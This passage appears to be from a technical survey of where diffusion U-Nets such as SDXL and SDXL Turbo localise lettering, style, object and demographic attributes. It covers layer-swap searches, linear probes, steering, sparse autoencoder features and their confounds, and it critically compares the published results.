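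### Searching for written words

The clearest case of localisation in SDXL is the text written inside a picture, such as the words on a road sign. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that determine these words. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the quoted word and gave the second prompt to one cross-attention layer at a time. A text-reading program then checked which word appeared.

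Three of the 70 layers stood out: 55, 56 and 57. The numbering runs from 0 to 69, so all three belong to up.0.2, the last block at 32×32. The researchers then swapped larger groups:

| Layers given the new word | Match with the new word | Match with the old word | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
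| 55–57 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 54–63 (all of up.0.2) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 34–63 (all of up.0.0 to up.0.2) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 0–69 (all layers) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

The first two columns of scores measure how well the characters found by the program match each word. Even SDXL's unaltered pictures score only 0.34, because the model spells badly, so altered pictures can't be expected to score much higher. Changing three layers affects the word nearly as much as changing all 70, and it disturbs the rest of the picture much less.

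The table also shows why neighbouring layers need testing together. Changing layer 55 alone weakens the old word but hardly introduces the new one. Changing layer 56 as well raises the match with the new word from 0.20 to 0.30. Someone who tested only layer 55 and scored only the new word would probably conclude that the layer had no role.

Two further tests suggest that these layers handle lettering in particular. When Staniszewski and colleagues gave these layers a prompt that changed both the word and the setting, the picture adopted the new word but kept its original setting. When they trained LoRA weights on different sets of three layers, this set improved SDXL's lettering far more than any other they tried, and some sets made it worse.

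The same search found that one of DeepFloyd's 22 layers controls written words, as does one of Stable Diffusion 3's 24. DeepFloyd therefore has a stable location for some properties, even though LocoGen failed on it. Other properties apparently have no stable location in the model, so researchers should report search results by concept as well as by model.

In SDXL, the best locations in network order are down.2.1 for objects, up.0.1 for style and faces, and up.0.2 for lettering. This looks like a progression from the whole to the parts, although all three blocks work at 32×32. Each group of selected layers also begins at the first or second layer of its ten-layer block, a pattern the searches were not designed to test. Text that enters early in a block has more layers in which to affect the image, so the start of a block may be an effective place to intervene for any concept.

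### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

The searches so far all change a word in the prompt, so they can't locate a choice that the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a model given the prompt "a photo of a person" must still draw someone of a particular apparent age and gender. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, published in April 2026, investigates where such choices become visible.

The researchers generated images from general prompts, stored the activations after each attention layer, and averaged them over all image positions. They used a separate classifier to label the images, for example as men or women. For each layer and time step, they trained a linear probe to predict the label from the averaged activation.

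In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes worked best around the middle block, and they were substantially more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. The researchers conclude that self-attention turns scattered cues in the initial noise into one consistent choice. For example, if hair in one part of the picture suggests a woman, self-attention can make the face match.

If the probes read each layer's own output, the comparison between the two layer types favors self-attention. For a given prompt, a cross-attention layer mixes the same text vectors in every image and only the proportions vary, so its output can differ only a little between two people generated from the same words. Self-attention mixes vectors computed from the image, so its output can reflect a difference that an earlier layer introduced.

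Steering provides a causal test. The researchers added each probe's direction to the activations of a few selected layers, aiming for a balanced set of people. They also tried fine-tuning with LoRA. The table gives the distance between the resulting mix of people and the target mix, so lower is better:

| Attribute | Original model | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention | Fine-tuning cross-attention | Fine-tuning self-attention |
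|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

If the target for gender is an even split, 0.564 corresponds to about 90 per cent of one gender, 0.365 to 76 per cent and 0.085 to 56 per cent. Steering by adding a direction after self-attention clearly worked better for all three attributes. With fine-tuning, self-attention worked better for gender, but cross-attention worked better for age and race. The advantage of self-attention therefore depends on whether the researchers steer the model or fine-tune it.

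The researchers steered in seven directions, such as "old" and "woman". For every direction, the layers they selected included the middle block's self-attention layer and at least one self-attention layer from the 16×16 level of the up path. A prompt swap could not have detected the role of these self-attention layers. But the researchers steered the selected layers together, so successful steering, like a successful h-space edit, doesn't show that the middle block itself determines which concept appears.

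The paper also argues that the model uses different mechanisms for choices the prompt leaves open and choices it specifies. Probes could distinguish activations produced by "a photo of a person" from those produced by more specific prompts, with test accuracies of 57 to 89 per cent, against 50 for guessing. However, the probes may have detected the extra words in the specific prompts. But in the same paper, steering directions learned from general and specific prompts reduced gender bias almost equally, to 0.089 and 0.087, which suggests that the two kinds of choice share much of their representation.

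For SDXL, the researchers used the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They steered 100 pictures towards Obama:

| Self-attention layers steered | Pictures showing Obama | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

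Selecting layers by probe accuracy clearly helped, although some of the pictures would have shown Obama without any steering. The 20 layers must come from at least two transformer blocks, since no block in SDXL has more than ten. LocoGen could change the president with only five cross-attention layers, all in up.0.1. A name in the prompt can override the model's usual answer in those five layers, but the model may form that answer across a wider part of the network.

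## Breaking block outputs into interpretable features in SDXL Turbo

Each search so far began with a concept the researchers had chosen, such as a style, a president or a word on a sign. Such a search can find layers that control the concept, but it can't list what a block contributes. Surkov and colleagues tried to make such a list for SDXL Turbo. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a block's output into thousands of recurring components, then studied when each component appears and how strengthening or removing it changes the picture.

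### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than an activation has numbers by giving each property its own direction in activation space. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so properties that occur together interfere, but only slightly if few are present at once.

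Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, illustrate the problem using one up-path layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched for the picture that most strongly activates a single channel of the layer, and one channel gave a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. The same search on the layer's SAE features often gave one recognisable subject, such as a human figure. They judged the pictures by eye and calibrated the method on only 30 channels and 30 features.

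An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of coefficients s, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation h′:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act))

h′ = W_dec · s + b_pre

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature, a direction f_ρ given by 1,280 numbers. The approximation is therefore a weighted sum of at most k features plus a constant.

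Suppose an SAE has five features and k = 2, and the encoder's scores are (0.3, 2.9, −1.2, 1.4, 0.1). The coefficients become (0, 2.9, 0, 1.4, 0), and the approximation is b_pre + 2.9·f₂ + 1.4·f₄. The real SAEs have 5,120 features for each block, four times the length of the activation.

Training minimises the squared error ‖h − h′‖² plus a smaller term for features that have stopped being used:

L = ‖h − h′‖² + (1/32) · ‖h − h′_aux‖²

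A feature counts as dead when its coefficient has been zero for the last 10 million training examples. The second term measures how well the 256 strongest dead features reconstruct h on their own, so that training can make them useful again. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features after training. The procedure uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

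### Choosing the blocks and the training data

The SAEs were trained on block updates to compare what different blocks do. An SAE trained on the state after a block would also capture what earlier blocks had contributed.

Other researchers have trained SAEs on the state. *CASL* trains them on the U-Net's bottleneck activation. In *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues meaningfully changed the picture by changing a single SAE unit in h-space at a single denoising step. As with Asyrp, this result is compatible with the middle block's own update having weak features.

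SDXL Turbo has the same 11 transformer blocks as SDXL. To choose among them, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update in turn and looked at how the image changed. Removing down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 or up.0.1 had the most impact. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the size and framing of objects. Without up.0.1, the image lost much of its colour and texture. The effects of removing mid.0 and up.0.0 were subtler.

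This ablation uses the original weights, so it avoids the retraining that makes most compression results hard to interpret. It ranks mid.0 above seven other transformer blocks, which is some evidence that mid.0's update matters. But the comparison was visual, and a block can be important without standing out visually. For example, up.0.2 was not selected, although Staniszewski and colleagues located SDXL's control of written words there.

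The training data came from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a large collection of machine-written captions for web images. SDXL Turbo generated a 512-pixel-wide picture for each caption in a single denoising step. At this size the four blocks work at 16×16, half the width and height they have in SDXL at 1024 pixels. Each picture therefore supplies 256 activations per block, for a total of 384 million per block. Each block has its own SAE, shared across all positions.

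### Switching features on and off

To insert a feature into part of a picture, the researchers add its direction to the block's update at the chosen positions:

ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + α · M_ij · f_ρ

ΔD_ij is the block's update at position (i, j). The mask M_ij is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere. α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the feature. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered state. In an application called SAEPaint, users draw the mask with a brush.

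This edit doesn't need the encoder. Adding the direction to the original update keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the rest of the picture.

Classifier-free guidance requires an adjustment. SDXL Turbo normally runs without it, but SDXL amplifies the difference between its two noise estimates by a factor w:

ε = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without)

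If adding the feature moves both estimates by the same amount δ, the final estimate moves by only δ, because the difference between them stays the same. Surkov and colleagues therefore add the feature in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the other. If the two effects are equal and opposite, the final estimate moves by (2w − 1)δ, or 9δ when w = 5.

Two variants of the edit help to show what a feature does. The first scales the feature wherever it is already active:

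ΔD′_ij = ΔD_ij + β · S_ij · f_ρ

S_ij is the feature's coefficient at that position. The second gives the model an empty prompt and replaces the block's whole update with one feature, to see what that feature produces without the block's other features.

### A sloth at a barbecue

One case study used a prompt for a cinematic picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue and examined the nine most active features in each block.

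In down.2.1, many features matched phrases in the prompt. Subtracting them removed objects such as tents, people in the background or chains of lights, or changed details such as a suit. Activating the same features with an empty prompt often created related objects.

The features of up.0.0 represented smaller parts, such as buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw and the top of a tent. Most had the expected effect when strengthened or weakened, but three did not. With an empty prompt, the block's features produced only abstract patterns, so they seem to depend on other blocks to provide the object that the details belong to.

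In up.0.1, features controlled light, shadow, the texture of hair and the balance of blue and orange. Strengthening a feature often had the opposite effect to weakening it, such as adding light instead of shadow. These features produced textures when applied to a whole picture with an empty prompt, but changed only the selected area when applied locally.

Features in mid.0 were active in consistent places, including the left side of animal faces, the chest, the neck and the left edge of the main object. Changing these features had very subtle effects.

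Surkov and colleagues call down.2.1 the composition block, up.0.0 the detail block and up.0.1 the style block. SDXL users already used those names for down.2.1 and up.0.1. "Composition" here mainly means what the scene contains, since typical captions for down.2.1's features are "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs", "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles".

The labels also describe tendencies rather than exclusive roles. Some of the features chosen to illustrate down.2.1 respond to cartoons and anime, which most people would call styles. In a conference presentation, Surkov and colleagues describe that block as changing style or adding objects. Conversely, the style block has features for tiger stripes and giraffe patterns, which help identify an animal.

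### How the four blocks compare

The researchers also computed statistics over many features:

| Measure | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of SAE features | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Specificity of single neurons | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Similarity to "texture" | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Colour variation in active areas | 86.2 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 73.8 | 90.7 |
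| Pixel change at strength −10 | 148.2 / 116.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 | 105.3 / 38.4 | 125.0 / 26.8 | – |
| Pixel change at strength +10 | 128.9 / 105.6 | 59.9 / 29.8 | 88.6 / 37.1 | 98.9 / 34.7 | – |

Specificity is the average CLIP similarity between ten pictures drawn from those that activate a feature most strongly. Pictures generated from the same prompt score 0.89. All four SAEs scored higher than single neurons, but by only 0.03 in the middle block, mid.0, compared with 0.11 in down.2.1 and 0.07 in each of the other two. High specificity doesn't guarantee a clear concept, since two pictures may have high CLIP similarity for a reason unrelated to the feature.

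The texture score compares the word "texture" with the picture that a feature produces from an empty prompt. Features in up.0.1 scored higher than photographs of real textures, which scored 0.18. Colour variation measures how far the pixels in a feature's active area differ from that area's average colour. It was clearly lowest for up.0.1, so those features tend to be active on areas of fairly uniform colour. This measure doesn't show whether the features cause the colour.

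For down.2.1, the researchers had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature from 14 example pictures. They then generated pictures from an empty prompt with the features activated. These pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.19 with the captions, compared with 0.21 for pictures that naturally activated the features and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o had not seen the empty-prompt pictures, so this is good evidence that the features cause the content they respond to. The other blocks have no equivalent test, because GPT-4o's captions for their subtler features were unsatisfactory.

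The researchers also used the captions to test whether features activate when they should. For each feature, they generated images from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its caption. The feature was active somewhere in 60 per cent of these images on average, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts. The misses may be due to poor captions or images that did not follow the prompt, as well as to unreliable features.

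### The size of a feature's effect

The pixel-change figures are sums of the differences in red, green and blue, so the maximum is 765. Each pair compares areas where the feature is active with areas where it is inactive, but the source is inconsistent about the order. The table's header puts the figure for outside the active area first, while the text describes the features of the two up-path blocks as acting more strongly inside it, which would require the opposite order.

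The text probably gives the right order. Under the header's order, features of up.0.1 would mostly alter the areas where they are inactive, but the brush edits with that block left the surroundings almost unchanged. If the text is right, subtracting a feature of mid.0 changed the active area by 69.2 and the rest by 32.2. For down.2.1 the figures were 148.2 and 116.0, so its features affected almost the whole picture.

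Under either order, mid.0 had the smallest effect in the first figure of each pair, less than half that of down.2.1. In the second figure, its effect was close to those of the two up-path blocks. So the middle block's features still have an effect, though it is weaker than that of the other blocks' features where effects are strongest.

A strength of −10 also does far more than remove a feature. In the scaling formula, β = −1 cancels the feature's contribution, while β = −10 cancels it and adds nine times as much in the opposite direction. The figures therefore compare how sensitive the picture is to large pushes along typical features, not how much would be lost if a feature were absent.

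### Transferring features between pictures

To test the features on more systematic edits, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark based on pairs of prompts that differ in one visual aspect. The pairs come from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. After checking the first 50 examples in each category by hand, they kept 296:

| Type of edit | Examples | Type of edit | Examples |
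|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | Change colour | 30 |
| Add object | 27 | Change material | 26 |
| Delete object | 43 | Change background | 46 |
| Change content | 21 | Change style | 47 |
| Change pose | 20 | | |

In one example, the original prompt is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the edit prompt replaces the bunny with a pig. The test runs as follows:

1. SDXL Turbo generates both pictures from the same initial noise, using four denoising steps.
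2. Grounded SAM2, a program that finds objects named in a text, outlines the bunny and the pig.
3. For each feature, the researchers average its coefficient over the steps and over the positions inside each outline.
4. They rank the features of all four blocks by how much more prominent they are in the pig than in the bunny.
5. They generate the bunny picture again, adding the features most typical of the pig and subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

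The ranking score is

γ_ρ = s_ρ(pig) / Σ s(pig) − s_ρ(bunny) / Σ s(bunny)

Each sum covers all features in the same block. A snout feature that supplied 3 per cent of the total inside the pig and 0.2 per cent inside the bunny would score 0.028. A fur feature that supplied 2 per cent of both totals would score zero, even if it mattered a lot to the picture.

The researchers used LPIPS to measure each edited image's visual distance from the original and CLIP to measure its similarity to the edit prompt. A good edit raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS distance small. They varied the number and strength of the transferred features to measure this trade-off.

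SAE features were compared with two alternatives. One transfers individual neurons (each block has 51,200). The other, called steering, transfers the difference between the whole updates without breaking them into features.

An early version of the study reported that SAE features allowed finer transfers than neurons or steering. The later version found no significant difference between the methods in most categories. Neurons did best at changing objects when larger changes to the picture were allowed. SAE features and steering both beat neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. The main advantage of SAE features over neurons was that several orders of magnitude fewer were needed.

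No method could change an animal's pose. The edit adds the same vector throughout an outlined area, which can make the area more pig-like but doesn't specify where each leg should go. Deleting an object often failed too, because the object reappeared elsewhere. When the researchers removed a laptop from a lion's table, for example, the prompt still mentioned a laptop. RIEBench is therefore a reasonable test of what objects look like but a poor one of how a scene is arranged.

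### Which blocks supplied the features

The ranking covers all four blocks together, so Surkov and colleagues could count how many of the selected features came from each. Features from up.0.0 were the most common for changing, adding and deleting objects, and for changing content and pose. Features from up.0.1 were the most common for colour, material, background and style. Few of the selected features came from down.2.1 or mid.0.

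This partly agrees with the prompt swaps in SDXL. Frenkel and colleagues found that up.0.0 strongly influenced the object and up.0.1 the colour, and LocoGen placed style in up.0.1. The background result is less expected, because most of the selected features came from up.0.1, the style block, even though replacing woods with a city changes what the scene contains.

The low count for down.2.1 surprised the researchers, because its features had been among the most powerful in hand-made edits. The paired prompts may explain it. Both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same words, so they tend to share a layout and a general type of subject, and the features they share cancel in the score. The pairing may also help up.0.0, because its features need a suitable context and the original picture already provides one, such as a head where the new ears can go.

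A second possible reason is that the count treats every selected feature equally. One "pig" feature in down.2.1 might do as much as separate features for the snout, ears and skin in up.0.0, but it would count as one feature instead of three. This is plausible because features in down.2.1 caused the largest pixel changes.

The low count for mid.0 doesn't necessarily mean that the block has little causal impact on the generation, which is how Surkov and colleagues interpret it. The ranking depends only on how active the features are, and it is done before anyone changes the picture. A low count means that few of mid.0's features differ strongly in their share of activity between the two prompts. If the block's update were spread over many features, each would have a small share, and few would reach the top of the ranking even if their combined effect were large.

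A fairer comparison would transfer features from one block at a time, adjust the strength until each edit reached the same LPIPS distance, and compare the gains in CLIP similarity. Adding pairs with different layouts would also test down.2.1's influence on composition.

### What the middle block might be doing

Surkov and colleagues don't settle on a role for mid.0. In one place they suggest that its features encode "more abstract concepts", and in another they associate the block with "low-level semantics". They also describe its role as less defined than those of the other blocks. The two descriptions are nearly opposite, so quoting either one alone as a finding about where high-level meaning is located would be misleading.

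The examples support a narrower description, since many of the features marked a part of an object or its position, such as the left side of a face. "Abstract" may simply mean that such a feature applies to many kinds of object. The researchers also suggest that some features may represent relations between objects, but report no test of this. Linear probes could read position from the state entering each of the four blocks, so position is not unique to the middle block.

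This pattern would fit a block that organises content introduced earlier, and prompt swaps can miss that role. Individual features in such a block could have weak effects because arranging an object may involve many features acting together.

Another experiment in the same study gives some evidence about the update as a whole. The researchers replaced one block's entire update with its SAE reconstruction and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. These results are for 100 prompts with k = 10:

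| Block | Variance explained by the SAE | Average pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 73.7% | 65.0 | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | 58.8% | 44.0 | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | 64.2% | 42.1 | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | 67.1% | 39.8 | 0.145 |

The reconstruction was least accurate for mid.0, which is consistent with an update spread over more features than k allows. Losing the unreconstructed part changed the picture about as much as the corresponding loss in up.0.0, so the middle block's update seems more important than its individual features suggest. It still had much less influence than the update from down.2.1, where a smaller relative error changed the picture more.

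The experiment doesn't show whether the error in the update removed a particular concept or only disturbed the picture, as random noise would. Comparing the reconstruction with random errors of the same size would help distinguish the two.

### How far the features can be trusted

Reconstruction error affects any conclusion that relies on a complete list of features, because a concept that appears to be missing from a block may be in the part of the update that the dictionary doesn't capture. Raising k from 10 to 20 increased the explained variance to between 66.5 and 78.8 per cent, and the benchmark used k = 160, but some of each update always remains unexplained. Lei and Yao (2026) found in *SharedSAE* that published SAEs of this kind left 42 to 56 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the block.

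Because k changed, the sloth case study and RIEBench also used different dictionaries. The case study used SAEs with at most ten active features per position, while RIEBench used SAEs that allowed 160. A feature described in the case study may have no exact counterpart among those counted in the benchmark.

The SAEs cover only the updates of transformer blocks, not the two residual blocks around mid.0, so a weak result for mid.0 may not apply to the whole middle block. Gupta and colleagues kept the first of those residual blocks when they compressed SDXL, which is a reason to test the residual blocks separately.

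SDXL Turbo is a distilled model that can produce a picture in one pass, so the network has to settle everything from the arrangement of the scene to the colour of the light in sequence within that pass, whereas SDXL can spread this work over many. Surkov and colleagues note that earlier research on multi-step models found layout forming first, then content, then material and style, and they see a similar order across Turbo's blocks. Blocks may specialise more in Turbo because it has fewer steps to divide the work between.

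Features learned from single-step pictures also worked in four-step Turbo and in SDXL itself without further training, and the SAEs still explained much of the variance. This suggests that distillation left many of the directions intact. It doesn't establish that each block has the same relative importance in SDXL, since the benchmark counts come only from Turbo. Researchers can also train SAEs directly on multi-step models. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a method for removing concepts, describes doing this by collecting block updates at several time steps, and Tinaz and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*.

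SAE features may not match the units the model uses. An SAE can split one concept among several features, or merge several concepts into one feature. In the sloth picture, at least three features of down.2.1 affected the chains of lights, so removing one left some of the lights in place. In a sample of mid.0's features, one was most active on images of a guitar pedal, a sapphire ring and a pink sneaker. These images may share a quality, perhaps the look of a product photograph, or the feature may combine unrelated concepts.

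Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs in language models, tests for a related fault called feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive when a more specific feature already covers the case. An "animal" feature might fail to respond to cats because the "cat" feature already includes the fact that a cat is an animal. Someone who relied on the animal feature would then underestimate how often a block represents animals.

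Feature splitting matters most when comparing blocks. If the SAE for up.0.0 split objects into more features than the SAE for down.2.1 did, up.0.0 would supply more of the selected features even if the two blocks had equal influence. Repeating the RIEBench counts with dictionaries of several sizes would show how much of the difference comes from the SAEs rather than the model.

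## What can be read from each block, and at which denoising step

Surkov and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on images that SDXL Turbo generated in a single step, so their results show almost nothing about how a block's contents change during denoising. In an ordinary diffusion model, those contents may change over dozens of steps. Researchers have studied this mainly by choosing a block and a noise level and measuring how much can be learned from the activation there.

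### Training a probe on one block

Most probing experiments on diffusion models start from labelled photographs. The researcher encodes a photograph as a latent, adds noise up to a chosen time step, runs the frozen U-Net once and stores the activation of one block. After repeating this for thousands of photographs, the researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from the stored activations and tests it on new photographs.

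Loos (2025), in *An analysis of representation similarities in latent diffusion models*, used a very simple probe. It averages the activation r over all positions and applies one linear layer:

r̄ = (1/wh) Σ r_xy

predicted class = argmax_i (W·r̄ + b)_i

Here w and h are the width and height of the activation, and W and b are the only trained parameters. The probe can only weight the channels and add them up, so high accuracy means the activation already separates the classes well. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form a linear layer can't use.

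The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, at time step 50:

| Activation taken after | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down path, level 1 | 31 | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| Down path, level 2 | 39 | 39 | 24 | 26 |
| Down path, level 3 | 49 | 50 | 53 | 57 |
| Down path, level 4 | 52 | 48 | – | – |
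| Middle block | 57 | 45 | 52 | 56 |
| Up path, level 1 | 51 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| Up path, level 2 | 51 | 49 | 29 | 35 |
| Up path, level 3 | 40 | 39 | 22 | 22 |
| Up path, level 4 | 29 | 22 | – | – |

In all four models, the deep part of the network gives better results than the outer levels. This fits the common account of the U-Net, but it doesn't single out the middle block. In SDXL, level 3 of the down path feeds straight into the middle block, so the two rows compare the state before the block with the state after it. Accuracy is 53 per cent before and 52 per cent after. On one other collection it stayed at 79 per cent, and on another it fell from 43 to 41. The middle block therefore doesn't make an object's class easier for a linear probe to read. It may still do something that a class label doesn't capture, such as arranging the object.

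Accuracy rises by five points across the middle block in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but falls by three in version 2.1, which has the same U-Net design, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where class information is easiest to read. The absolute figures should be read with some caution, because Loos enlarged 32-pixel photographs to 512 pixels, which blurs them, and SDXL normally works at 1024.

### Breeds and broader categories

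Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, in *Revelio*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an empty prompt and used a larger probe. It has four convolutional layers before the averaging step, so it can use the spatial arrangement of the activation as well as its overall content. They tested it on the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF:

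| Model | Bottleneck, t = 25 | Bottleneck, t = 200 | Up path, level 2, t = 25 | Up path, level 2, t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.97% | 68.03% | 88.61% | 86.89% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 56.80% | 56.15% | 84.74% | 81.77% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61.16% | 54.08% | 84.08% | 76.09% |

Level 2 of the up path was far better than the bottleneck in every model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it also gave the best results for aircraft types. The gap between the two locations was much smaller on Caltech-101, which has broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships. Kim and colleagues suggest that a coarse shape is enough to recognise an elephant, but telling two breeds apart takes finer information.

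They also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, averaged over all positions. For each feature, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. A low value is meant to show that the feature responds to one class:

| Location in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
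| Up path, level 1 | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Up path, level 2 | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Up path, level 3 | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

If the labels are simply class numbers, this measure depends on their arbitrary order, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. Ten photographs chosen at random from 37 numbered breeds would score about 10, so the pet figures are all close to chance. For Caltech-101, the chance value would be about 27 if the classes were equally common, so the bottleneck's 9.35 is clearly below chance.

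With pet photographs, bottleneck features responded to animals lying on blankets or dogs seen from the side. Features at level 2 of the up path responded to Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs, and those at level 3 responded to grass. With Caltech-101, the bottleneck had features for ships and elephants, while level 2 had features for sketches and white backgrounds. The bottleneck seems to represent overall shape and placement, which are enough to identify an elephant but not a dog's breed.

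The choice of probe may account for part of the accuracy gap. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the activation after level 2 of the up path has 16 times as many positions as the middle block, and a convolutional probe can use them. Loos's probe averages over positions, and it scores 57 per cent at the middle block and 51 per cent at level 2. The two studies also used different photographs and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the probe.

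High accuracy in the up path doesn't show that the information passed through the bottleneck, since skip connections also carry it over from the down path. Kim and colleagues left the down path out of their comparison for this reason, so the comparison can't show whether a breed can already be read from the down path.

What can be read from a block also depends on the noise level. Dog breeds were easiest to read at t = 25, whereas the bottleneck features for Caltech-101 were purest at t = 200. Pure noise is t = 1,000, so both steps come late in image generation. At t = 25 the latent is almost clean and already shows the dog. These probes therefore measure how well each block represents an existing image, and the blocks that do this best may not be the ones that determine what appears in a generated image.

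### Comparing objects without a trained classifier

*Diff-Props* (Bonechi, Andreini and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, covers the part of the down path that *Revelio* leaves out. It ran Stable Diffusion at t = 0 on 1,000 photographs each from Pascal VOC and COCO, averaged the activation inside each object's outline, and measured the distances between these averages.

If a layer represents what an object is, two dogs in different pictures should be closer together than a dog and a sofa in the same picture. The average distances for COCO were:

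| Layers | Same class, different pictures | Different classes, same picture |
|---|---|---|
| All 64×64 layers | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| All 32×32 layers | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 16×16 layers of the up path | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| First 16×16 layer of the down path | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Second 16×16 layer of the down path | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Only the first 16×16 layer of the down path clearly had the expected order, with objects of the same class closer together than objects from the same picture. At 64×64, at 32×32 and in the up path, objects from the same picture were closer. These differences were small compared with the spread within each group, which was mostly 0.12 to 0.15 at 32×32 and 16×16.

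Bonechi and colleagues found that object identity is partly readable before the 8×8 bottleneck. This would be expected if the down path supplies much of the meaning there, as the removal experiments suggested. The study left out the bottleneck itself, so the results don't show how it compares with the other layers.

### Position and other confounds

Activations also contain information unrelated to what a picture shows. Loos and Linhardt (2025), in *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, trained a linear probe to predict the row and column of a single activation vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probe was more than 90 per cent accurate from level 3 of the down path to level 2 of the up path. These deep blocks have coarser grids, which make the task easier, but the probe was still more accurate on them when Loos and Linhardt scored the outer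 blocks on an equally coarse grid.

The U-Net receives no explicit information about position. Loos suggests that its positional signal comes from the convolutions, which pad the edges of each activation with zeros and so let the network detect the border. In one test, the signal did seem to depend on the distance to the nearest edge.

In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues' position probes were between 95.57 and 99.44 per cent accurate across down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1.

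Position can distort comparisons between activations. Loos matched each point in a photograph to the most similar point in its mirror image. In uniform areas such as grass, the match often stayed at the same coordinates instead of moving to the mirrored position. When he matched corresponding points on objects in different photographs, he estimated that this bias increased total errors by 5.48 per cent at level 1 of the up path and by 0.027 per cent at level 2.

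Loos and Linhardt describe two further anomalies:

- **Corners.** In the deep blocks, activations at the corners of a picture resemble one another whatever the picture shows. To rule out similar content as the cause, they compared the same parts of each photograph when they lay at the corners and when they did not.
- **Very large activations.** In about a quarter of the photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had small patches of unusually large activations at level 2 of the up path. The patches were mostly two positions wide and two high. Their average cosine similarity to one another was about 0.80, compared with 0.055 for activations at that level in general.

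Loos found the corner effect in SDXL as well, but not the large patches. A trained probe can learn to ignore such patches, and in a depth-estimation test the probe did no worse on them, but a direct measure of similarity can't learn to ignore them. The patches disappear when no noise is added, so they probably did not affect *Diff-Props*, but position and corners may have.

Loos also used matching to test how much each block depends on colour. He gradually exchanged the red and blue channels of a photograph and matched it to the original. Accuracy fell in the outer blocks but barely changed in the deep blocks. Position could have helped the deep blocks here, so he repeated the colour change with pairs of different photographs, where position helps little. The three blocks that did this task well, all in the up path, were again fairly robust to the colour change. This supports the part of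 the common account that links the outer blocks to colour.

### Why readable information may go unused

A U-Net has to estimate the noise at every point of the latent, so much of what is visible in the latent is likely to pass through it. A probe may identify a dog's breed simply because the activation preserves the shape of the dog's ears and the texture of its coat, and later layers may use those features without using the breed. Similarly, position may be readable as a by-product of padding, whether or not the model needs positional information.

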